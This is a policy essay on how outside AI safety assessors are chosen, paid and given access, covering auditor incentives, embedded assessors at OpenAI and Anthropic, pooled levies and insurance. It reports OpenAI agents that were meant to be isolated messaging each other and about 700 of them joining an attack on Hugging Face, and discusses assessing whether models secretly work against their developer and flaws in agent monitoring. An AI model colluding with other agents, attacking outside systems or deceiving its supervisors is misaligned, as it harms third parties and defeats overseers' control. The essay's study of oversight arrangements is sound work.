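Another argument for letting developers choose and pay their auditors is that they will share more with an auditor they trust. This is plausible, and the Gujarat experiment can't refute it, because an auditor can sample a plant's smoke without its operators' trust. But trust doesn't seem to require payment. Anthropic let METR attack its monitoring, although METR takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic did have to agree to this, so the argument supports giving developers a say in who examines them more than it supports having them pay. Even giving them a say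 has a drawback, since evaluators depend on being invited back.

An assigned auditor could also earn a developer's trust if it stayed long enough. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time when a client's business takes long to learn.

### Rotation, fixed fees, disclosure and advisory bans

Some remedies still let the developer hire the auditor but reduce what the auditor gains from being lenient. The table applies the earlier formula to the auditor that expects $1 million in future profit.

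| Change to the example | How much exposure must cost to keep the auditor strict |
|---|---|
| None | More than $6 million |
| The auditor also sells advice worth $5 million in profit | More than $36 million |
| The auditor must leave after one more year | More than $1.2 million |
| Random rechecks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | More than $1.5 million |
| Someone else chooses the auditor, and it sells the developer nothing else | Any amount |

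Rotation is probably less effective than this example suggests, because the example has only one client. An auditor that must leave one developer may still want a reputation for leniency to attract others. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common because the plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. In AI, rotation would also remove an auditor just as it had come to understand the developer's systems.

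A fixed fee prevents auditors from undercutting each other by skipping work, but the fee alone gives most auditors no financial reason to do the work. In the Gujarat experiment, the fee was about $420 more per audit than other plants paid, while doing the measurements properly cost auditors an estimated $520 more.

Disclosing payments helps readers decide how far to trust a report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that publishing the terms of an audit may also improve its quality. But disclosure will change little if readers have no better report to use. Gujarat's regulator knew who paid the auditors, yet it treated their reports as useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

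Advisory fees may tempt auditors more than audit fees do, and a ban on advisory work would remove that temptation. In 2010, 44% of the Gujarat plants that chose their own auditors also hired an environmental consultant, and on average they paid the consultant more than plants paid for an audit. Kalkar and colleagues want to stop AI verifiers from selling advice or help with repairs to the developers they examine. The ban would also have to cover other kinds of business. Accenture, for example, promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Still, false reports fell by 80% in the Gujarat experiment even though plants remained free to hire consultants, which suggests that a ban is less important than assigning auditors independently and rechecking their work.

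Another option is to limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor paid equally by five frontier developers, with no other clients, would get 20% of its fees from each. To meet the 10% benchmark, it would have to earn at least half its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, which would leave auditors more dependent on each developer than other fields allow.

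## Assessors embedded inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An assessor that refuses a developer's fees, as METR does, still depends on the developer for access. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outsiders work on their premises with internal models and records. The companies chose these embedded assessors and set many of the terms.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine how the agents had behaved. OpenAI first gave the three assessors two days, starting on the evening of July 29. It invited them back on August 5 and 6, after they questioned in their first report how OpenAI had put the data together. After they pointed out gaps in the records in their second report, OpenAI gave them a fuller set on August 15 and 16.

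The extra visits helped clarify the agents' messages. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that the word "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the group's work. METR eventually concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators relied heavily on error-prone AI agents to read the material.

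METR accepted free computing but no fee, yet OpenAI still had a great deal of control over what METR could investigate and publish. It limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on July 7, which covers nearly all the records the investigators read. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

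OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day. The investigators had not seen it, and checking it was outside their scope. They therefore verified a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about how OpenAI handled the incident.

METR also worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, a pressure that refusing money does not remove. It says this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

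A separate trial overlapped with this investigation. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

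### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models behaved as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow and also promised "employee-like access".

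Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded assessor. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the assessors will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about releasing them, and speak directly to employees. It also says many details are still undecided, including how the assessors should report their findings.

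Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Together that is about $400 million a year, nearly three times the $139 million estimated earlier for ten teams at each of five developers. But the investment is meant for "building capacity", so much of it could go to training staff or developing tools. Accenture can also use that capacity for other clients, since the partnership is not exclusive.

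On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators that were not owned or governed by any frontier developer, did no other significant business with one, and were paid regardless of their findings. These conditions would allow an ordinary fee, so Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture may be acceptable. The second condition is a bigger problem for Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies.

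METR refuses fees, but critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, also question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

OpenAI published principles for outside assessments on September 22. Under these principles, a safety claim should be specific enough to test and should state its assumptions and limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This would help with the vagueness that has made earlier claims hard to verify. OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether the evidence for its claims holds up and whether its staff followed the conditions attached to them. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

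### What the agreements allow

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, METR and Transluce are established evaluators of AI models, while Goodfire specializes in analyzing models' internal workings. The table compares their terms with Accenture's. "Unclear" marks terms that cannot be determined from the public statements cited here.

| Term | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
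|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear | Unclear; investment planned over five years |
| Team size | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Subject | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging models during training | Model behavior and safeguards |
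| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Samples of saved models, training and test records, and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Comparable to an employee's |
| Who approves staff contacts | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear; direct contact promised |
| Who may redact | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear |
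| Payment | OpenAI supplies computing; any fee unclear | METR's policy is to refuse fees but accept free computing | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Unclear | Anthropic pays |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and may choose its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

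Apollo will check four claims: that training gave the models no reason to subvert OpenAI's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that the models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could contradict these safety claims, so the assessment is closer to verification than most past outside testing. Apollo plans two public reports, which will include questions it could not assess.

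Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's rule that it cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds no log to prove it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps keep Apollo from publishing rumors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that is hardest to get from documents.

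Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in the most detail. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who are embedded, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the unredacted findings.

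Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found a similar model deceiving its supervisors, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Goodfire's role is further from verification. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The reported offer is relevant to Goodfire's independence, though Goodfire may still do honest work.

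### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many AI safety researchers said the November agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said in an NPR story that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones argued that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what it covers and can set different terms for each assessor.

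OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use.

The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. A lack of standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but not why OpenAI promised more in September than it gave in November. Some guidance also existed, in AEF-1 and in a detailed proposal that METR published in October.

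OpenAI's promise of deeper access is harder to judge. At least one important term has improved since the summer trial, which did not let evaluators disclose redactions. Apollo and Transluce are now allowed to say how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the agreements as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners, but also to insist that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

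It is too early to conclude that Anthropic has done better. Its public description of Accenture's access is much closer to the September pledge, but it has published fewer of the terms that would limit that access. OpenAI has attracted more criticism partly because its assessors disclosed their restrictions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, while OpenAI was negotiating with assessors, it fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni says he was also involved in it.

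Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

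In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

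OpenAI says the three researchers repeatedly broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says its investigation found a more serious breach of trust than the researchers' public letter describes. It denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns and says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include continuing to work with outside researchers.

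OpenAI has not publicly specified the breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. It may have had good grounds, since companies have a legitimate interest in stopping leaks and AI developers worry that embedded assessors could carry secrets to rivals. But even justified dismissals can make assessments worse, because an engineer who doesn't know which conversations with METR might get her fired will probably say less. The three researchers said that former colleagues were already afraid to speak.

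OpenAI could write a rule that lists the information employees may share with an approved assessor, explains how to share anything more sensitive, and protects anyone who follows the procedure from punishment. Employees would then know what they were allowed to share, and OpenAI could more easily prove that someone had broken the rule.

### What happened in aviation

American aviation shows that employee-level access alone doesn't guarantee a good check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to inspect every part of a new airplane, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. These employees know the product and can talk to its engineers, but their salaries and careers depend on the company whose work they approve.

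Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had left much of the safety review of this software to Boeing. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who were deciding what training airline pilots would need.

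In 2020 Congress kept the system of delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve the manufacturer's employees who act on the agency's behalf, the manufacturer may not interfere with their work, and they have a right to talk to the FAA directly. All three changes concern the employees' independence from their managers, though the manufacturer still pays them.

Embedded AI assessors are in some ways more independent than the FAA's delegates, since they work for other organizations. But the delegates exercise a regulator's authority and can withhold an approval that the manufacturer needs, while Apollo and Transluce can only write reports. If OpenAI ignores a finding, no agency behind them can stop it from using the model.

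A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, has when it investigates crashes. Manufacturers supply technical experts, but the NTSB decides what to examine and writes its own conclusions. By contrast, METR's investigators had no power to demand records and did not fully control what they published.

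### Terms that matter more than the fee

The public learns of a fault from an assessor only if the fault is within the assessor's scope, the assessor finds it, and the finding is published. If an unpaid assessor is allowed to examine 30% of the relevant systems, finds half of the faults there, and publishes 90% of its findings, the public learns of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 13.5% of all faults. If a paid assessor instead examined 90% of the systems, also found half of the faults there, and withheld a third of its findings to please the client, the public would still learn of 0.9 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 30% of all faults.

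In this made-up example, the paid assessor would have to suppress 70% of its findings before it did as badly as the unpaid one. The fee still matters, because the paid assessor might suppress the most serious findings first. But an unpaid assessor whose scope the developer restricts is not necessarily a better check than a paid one.

Control over scope is probably the most important term. A developer that chooses which models and records an assessor sees can steer the assessor away from a problem without editing the report. The developer may have good security reasons for refusing a request, but someone else should be able to review the refusal. Transluce's right to appeal to a board committee is a start, although that committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation.

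The right to publish comes next, including the right to say what the developer withheld. Transluce's promise to list the requests it was refused has almost no downside and would be useful in every agreement. A ban on publishing results about internal models has a much larger downside, because developers can use such models for months before the public sees them. Delaying publication would protect secrets with less harm than a permanent ban.

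The assessor also needs some assurance that it can return. METR worried about being invited back even though no money was at stake, so an assessor with a guaranteed follow-up would find it easier to publish bad news. A multi-year contract could provide this assurance, as long as the developer could not end it because of an unfavorable report.

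## Levies, assigned verifiers and insurers

Even with a multi-year contract, the developer chooses its verifier. Under a pooled levy, every covered developer pays into a common fund, and the fund's administrator chooses and pays the verifiers. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that this arrangement can lead auditors to report more honestly. Insurers and large customers could also pay for verification, because they can lose money when an AI system fails.

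### From the budget to the finished audit

Kalkar and colleagues describe a pooled levy in the most detail. A law would require developers to pay into a fund. The fund's administrator would be part of the body that licenses verifiers but would have separate governance that excludes both developers and verifiers.

A publicly accountable body would first approve the fund's budget and fees, and independent auditors would check the fund's accounts every year and publish the results. The administrator would then divide the cost among developers according to how much verification work each is likely to require. Developers would pay more if they had several model families, made frequent major changes or built systems that are hard to assess. A sliding scale would lower the fees for smaller firms.

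Developers would pay in advance, so a company that disliked a finding could not withhold the verifier's payment. The law would have to specify what happens to unspent money, how the fund refills its reserve, and what happens if the fund becomes insolvent.

To get an assignment, a verifier would submit a plan for the assessment. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject any plan that lacked the necessary expertise, staff or security before comparing prices. If three firms bid to test a developer's biological safeguards and one employed no virologist, the committee would reject that firm however low its price, then choose between the other two on quality and price or by rotation. The developer could object that a firm had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not request the firm it expected to be more lenient.

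The verifier would receive its fee in stages, as it finished collecting data, delivered its evidence and submitted its final report. The fee would be the same however many faults it found. The administrator would check that qualified people had followed the approved plan, but would not see the findings, so it could not reward a verifier for them. Unlike a bounty, this fee would pay a good verifier even when everyone complies, but it would give the verifier no immediate financial reason to look beyond its plan.

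Quality reviews would have to provide that reason. The licensing body would inspect a random sample of finished assessments and any that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. A verifier whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one that failed repeatedly would get no new assignments. Good reviews would help a verifier win more work, so its future income would depend on accuracy rather than the developer's goodwill. The weakness is that the licensing body would be judging firms it had licensed, so a long list of bad audits would embarrass it too.

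A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and for investigations after incidents. Neither the developers nor the original verifier could veto a repeat.

### What 0.1% of revenue would buy

Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at over $47 billion in May. A 0.1% levy on those revenues would raise about $87 million a year, with $40 million from OpenAI and $47 million from Anthropic, or less than nine hours of revenue for each company. Later reports put both companies' revenue higher, so the same rate would now raise more.

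Kalkar and colleagues would divide the fund into five accounts but do not say how large each should be. The percentages below are only an illustration.

| Account | What it pays for | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned assessments | 60% | $52 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests and incident investigations | 15% | $13 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, proficiency tests and reusable methods | 10% | $9 million |
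| Public reporting | Publishing combined findings | 5% | $4 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and financial audits | 10% | $9 million |

At AVERI's rate of about $460,000 per staff-year, the core account would pay for about 113 assessors, excluding computing costs, or roughly nine teams of six at each of the two companies. If each assessor used as much computing as METR's investigators did in the Hugging Face case, the same money would pay for about 24 assessors, or two teams at each company. The reserve could pay to repeat about 14 of the four-month assessments estimated earlier at $0.9 million each, again excluding computing costs.

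A levy this small would therefore pay for a serious program at two developers, but not if the program also had to analyze enormous records every month.

### A voluntary fund or a compulsory one

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary version in 2025, the AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they expected to be $10 million to $50 million per company. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members and provide the first money, and philanthropies could add to it. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and they think this would ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. As in the later proposal, the fund would select and pay the assessors. It would also rotate them after a set period.

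The voluntary fund has the large advantage that it could start without waiting for a legislature. Its weakness is that contributors can leave. In the example above, the fund would lose 54% of its money if Anthropic left after a harsh report, and the staff would know this whenever they assigned a verifier. With two large contributors, pooling the money mostly shifts dependence on the client from the auditor to the fund.

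Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company has little capital spending of its own, while the cloud company may spend billions on the same chips.

Existing voluntary funds have partly solved the problem of funders leaving. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, for six years. The trust is irrevocable, but the board relies on Meta to add more money. Clothing brands that join the International Accord, which promotes safety in textile and garment factories, pay fees on a sliding scale, but brands that stay out pay nothing. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers, and has separate committees to oversee and review its research. An AI fund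 could likewise require several years' contributions upfront and add some public money.

A regulator can also assign a verifier without a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person", and the firm pays. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer. If the firm does, the reviewer again has a reason to please it, although the regulator has still required the review.

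Brundage and colleagues do not yet endorse a levy or any other way of paying, but they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have reasons to want an accurate result.

### Charging by revenue, computing power or models

The basis of the levy determines who pays for most of the checking. Suppose a fund needs $87 million from three developers. The first sells the most, the second sells less but uses as much computing power, and the third is a small company that releases models often.

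| Developer | Revenue | Share of computing power | Major models a year | Charge by revenue | Charge by computing | Charge by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $60 billion | 45% | 3 | $60 million | $39 million | $26 million |
| Challenger | $25 billion | 45% | 2 | $25 million | $39 million | $17 million |
| Small company | $2 billion | 10% | 5 | $2 million | $9 million | $44 million |

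Revenue roughly follows ability to pay and is the easiest of the three to verify, because accountants already audit it. But a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. If a company has many other products, someone also has to decide how much of its advertising or software revenue comes from AI.

Computing power tracks what a model can do more closely. But only the developer knows exactly how much it used, so the fund would need verifiers even to calculate what each developer owes. Brundage and colleagues warn that such measures go out of date. Early rules counted the computing used in a model's initial training, but reinforcement learning and the computing used to run a model have since become more important. A levy on one kind of computing would encourage developers to shift to another.

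A levy based on the number of models would match the verifiers' workload most closely, but it would cost the small company 2.2% of its revenue. Developers could also cut their bills by describing a new model as an update or by keeping it for internal use. Worse, the fund would earn $8.7 million for each model, so it would lose that income if a developer cancelled a model because of the verifiers' findings.

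The most practical choice is probably a charge on revenue, with a minimum fee for any company that trains models above a certain size. Developers that need unusually expensive checks could pay a surcharge based on the workload.

The fund's income also depends on whether the law fixes the rate or the budget. At a fixed 0.1%, the fund would lose half its income if developers' sales fell by half, although their models would be no safer. If the fund instead set a budget of $87 million and divided the bill among developers, the same fall in sales would raise the rate to 0.2% and leave the number of assessors unchanged.

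### The levy behind American audit oversight

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, gets most of its money from a compulsory levy based on its budget. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, the levy for 2026 is $306 million. Public companies pay $280.3 million of it and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities) pay $25.7 million. A public company's share depends on its market value, which is public, and a company that doesn't pay can face legal action.

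The PCAOB's levy pays for oversight of auditors, not the audits themselves, so the fund that Kalkar and colleagues want would go considerably further. The levy is good evidence that a law can make an industry pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year for oversight, but it doesn't show whether a central body would assign auditors well. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who gave too little attention to detail or just ticked boxes, so paying for oversight has not fully solved the problem.

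Industry money has not protected the PCAOB from politics either. The PCAOB set its 2026 budget at $362.1 million, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator (PCAOB, 2025). King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that the SEC approved it in January. The budget was 9.4% smaller than in 2025, and the levy fell by almost a fifth, from $375.9 million. The PCAOB expected to have 817 staff at the end of 2026, 47 fewer than a year earlier.

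Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the levy "functions as a tax" on public companies, and in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026) he called the smaller budget an "initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". He may be right that the PCAOB was spending too much. But an AI fund that needed a political appointee's approval every year would face much the same danger as CAISI, even if developers supplied all the money. Approving its budget for several years at a time would reduce that danger.

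### Drug companies and the speed of review

American drug companies have paid for part of the government's review of their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In fiscal 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. Fees now cover most of the cost of its drug reviews. A company cannot choose its reviewers, and the FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug.

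In return for the industry's fees, the FDA agreed to review deadlines, now about ten months for a standard application, and reviews became much faster. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry. The current law expires in September 2027.

Evidence on whether this arrangement changed the FDA's judgment is mixed. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012. The economist Ernst Berndt and his co-authors, however, found in 2005 that approvals had become faster without a significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn from sale.

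These findings can all be right, because a deadline may rush the decisions made just before it without making the average decision noticeably worse. The effects of the fees and the deadlines are hard to separate because they arrived together, but the deadlines seem the more likely cause of any harm. An AI levy should therefore not come with a promise to finish assessments by a developer's planned release date. Developers that pay for verification will want it done quickly, and evaluators already complain of having too little time.

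User fees can also replace the public money they were meant to supplement. To prevent this, the American law lets the FDA collect drug fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a minimum. A similar rule could stop Congress from using an AI levy as a reason to cut CAISI's funding.

### The European platform fee and its lawsuits

The European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission estimates its costs for the coming year. It then divides them among the services in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*.

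The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that the fees charged under the system in 2025 came to €54.8 million and that every company paid on time. The Commission had forecast costs of €58.2 million for 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired 80 new staff later than planned. It will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

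Dividing the fee has caused more trouble. No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, a limit that, according to EUR-Lex, takes account of companies that make losses. The other companies cover the resulting shortfall. If three services with equal numbers of users shared a cost of €48 million, each would owe €16 million, but if one made a loss, it would owe nothing and the other two would owe €24 million each.

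This happened in the first year, when Snap, the owner of Snapchat, confirmed that it would pay nothing (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Meta and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, objected that a company could escape the fee even if it had more users or caused regulators more work than one that paid, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. Their objection had merit, since losses are a poor measure of how much supervision a company needs.

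Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions because of how the Commission had adopted its method for counting users. The Commission had relied on two outside data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, to count users (General Court of the European Union, *TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). The court ruled that the counting method was so essential to the fee that the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a more formal kind of legislation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee*, 2025). It found no error in the companies' duty to pay, and it let the decisions stand for at most 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could correct its method.

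Both judgments are under appeal. When the Commission reported in March 2026, they were among eleven pending cases about three years of fees. Google, Amazon and Zalando have also sued. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) says that the newest cases challenge the use of a whole group's profits as well as how users are counted. An AI law could avoid some of these disputes by putting the formula in the statute and using figures that auditors have already checked.

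The DSA now also covers a frontier developer, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Its fee would help pay for supervision of matters such as illegal content, not for audits of its claims about its models. If OpenAI makes a loss, the limit on fees could reduce its fee to nothing. A levy on AI developers with the same limit could miss companies that are spending heavily to build the most capable models.

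### When there is nobody else to assign

A fund can choose freely among verifiers only if several are qualified. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized organizations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Apollo Research, for example, had about 15 to 20 staff. Brundage and colleagues thought the field could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower levels of assurance, but not at the highest.

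If only two firms can test a developer's biological safeguards and one has a conflict of interest, the developer knows which firm it will get. The fund cannot suspend that firm for poor work without stopping the tests, and the firm may raise its price. A higher levy would not quickly fix the shortage of testers, since the Commission's slow hiring suggests that money can arrive well before staff do.

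Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund to train people and support new verifiers. They would also let several specialist firms work together, with one of them accountable for the result. In the first years, it would make sense to spend more than the illustrative 10% on training and new verifiers, and to assess only the most important claims.

### Boiler inspectors and AI insurers

Insurers have paid for safety inspections since at least the 1860s. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several others, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this association as the beginning of the first TÜV, one of the German inspection organizations that now certify products such as cars and medical devices. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company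 began selling insurance and inspections together in 1866.

Inspection made financial sense for boiler insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 boilers, and each has a 1% chance a year of an explosion that costs the insurer $50,000. It expects to pay out $500,000 a year. If a yearly inspection costs $100 per boiler and halves the risk, the insurer spends $100,000 on inspections and expects to pay out $250,000 less. It also wants the inspector to be strict, because it pays for the explosions that a lenient inspector fails to prevent.

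Some insurers now cover AI in a similar way. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up AI Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. Others prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability insurance. An insurer that uses such a clause has little reason to pay for an AI audit.

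Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks. They also want governments to buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers it. This purchasing rule would create customers for AI insurance, but it would not by itself make insurers willing to cover the worst risks.

### Losses above the policy limit

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses it will not have to pay. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $500 million, and a $1 million audit would halve each of two risks.

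| Risk | Yearly chance | Total harm | What the audit saves the insurer | What the audit saves society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large leak of customers' data | 2% | $200 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| A catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $250,000 | $500 million |

The insurer would pay for the audit that prevents leaks but not for the one that prevents catastrophes, although the second is worth 250 times as much to society. Raising the policy limit to $5 billion would make the second audit worth $2.5 million to the insurer, but few insurers could afford many such policies.

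Catastrophes are also hard to insure because they may affect many customers at once. Boilers usually fail one at a time, so premiums from the other owners cover each loss. A fault in one widely used AI model could lead thousands of businesses to file claims in the same week. Insurers have decades of records on boilers but none on an AI catastrophe, so they can only guess at a fair premium for covering one.

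Even below the limit, a liability insurer pays only for harm its client is legally responsible for. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think that insurance will encourage good assessments only if liability law clearly assigns responsibility for what advanced AI systems do. An insurer can also protect itself by raising the premium instead of making the developer fix the fault. It has little reason to publish an audit, since rival insurers could use the results to set their own prices. The developer can still choose its insurer, although an insurer that wins business by asking few questions will eventually have to pay claims on risks it missed.

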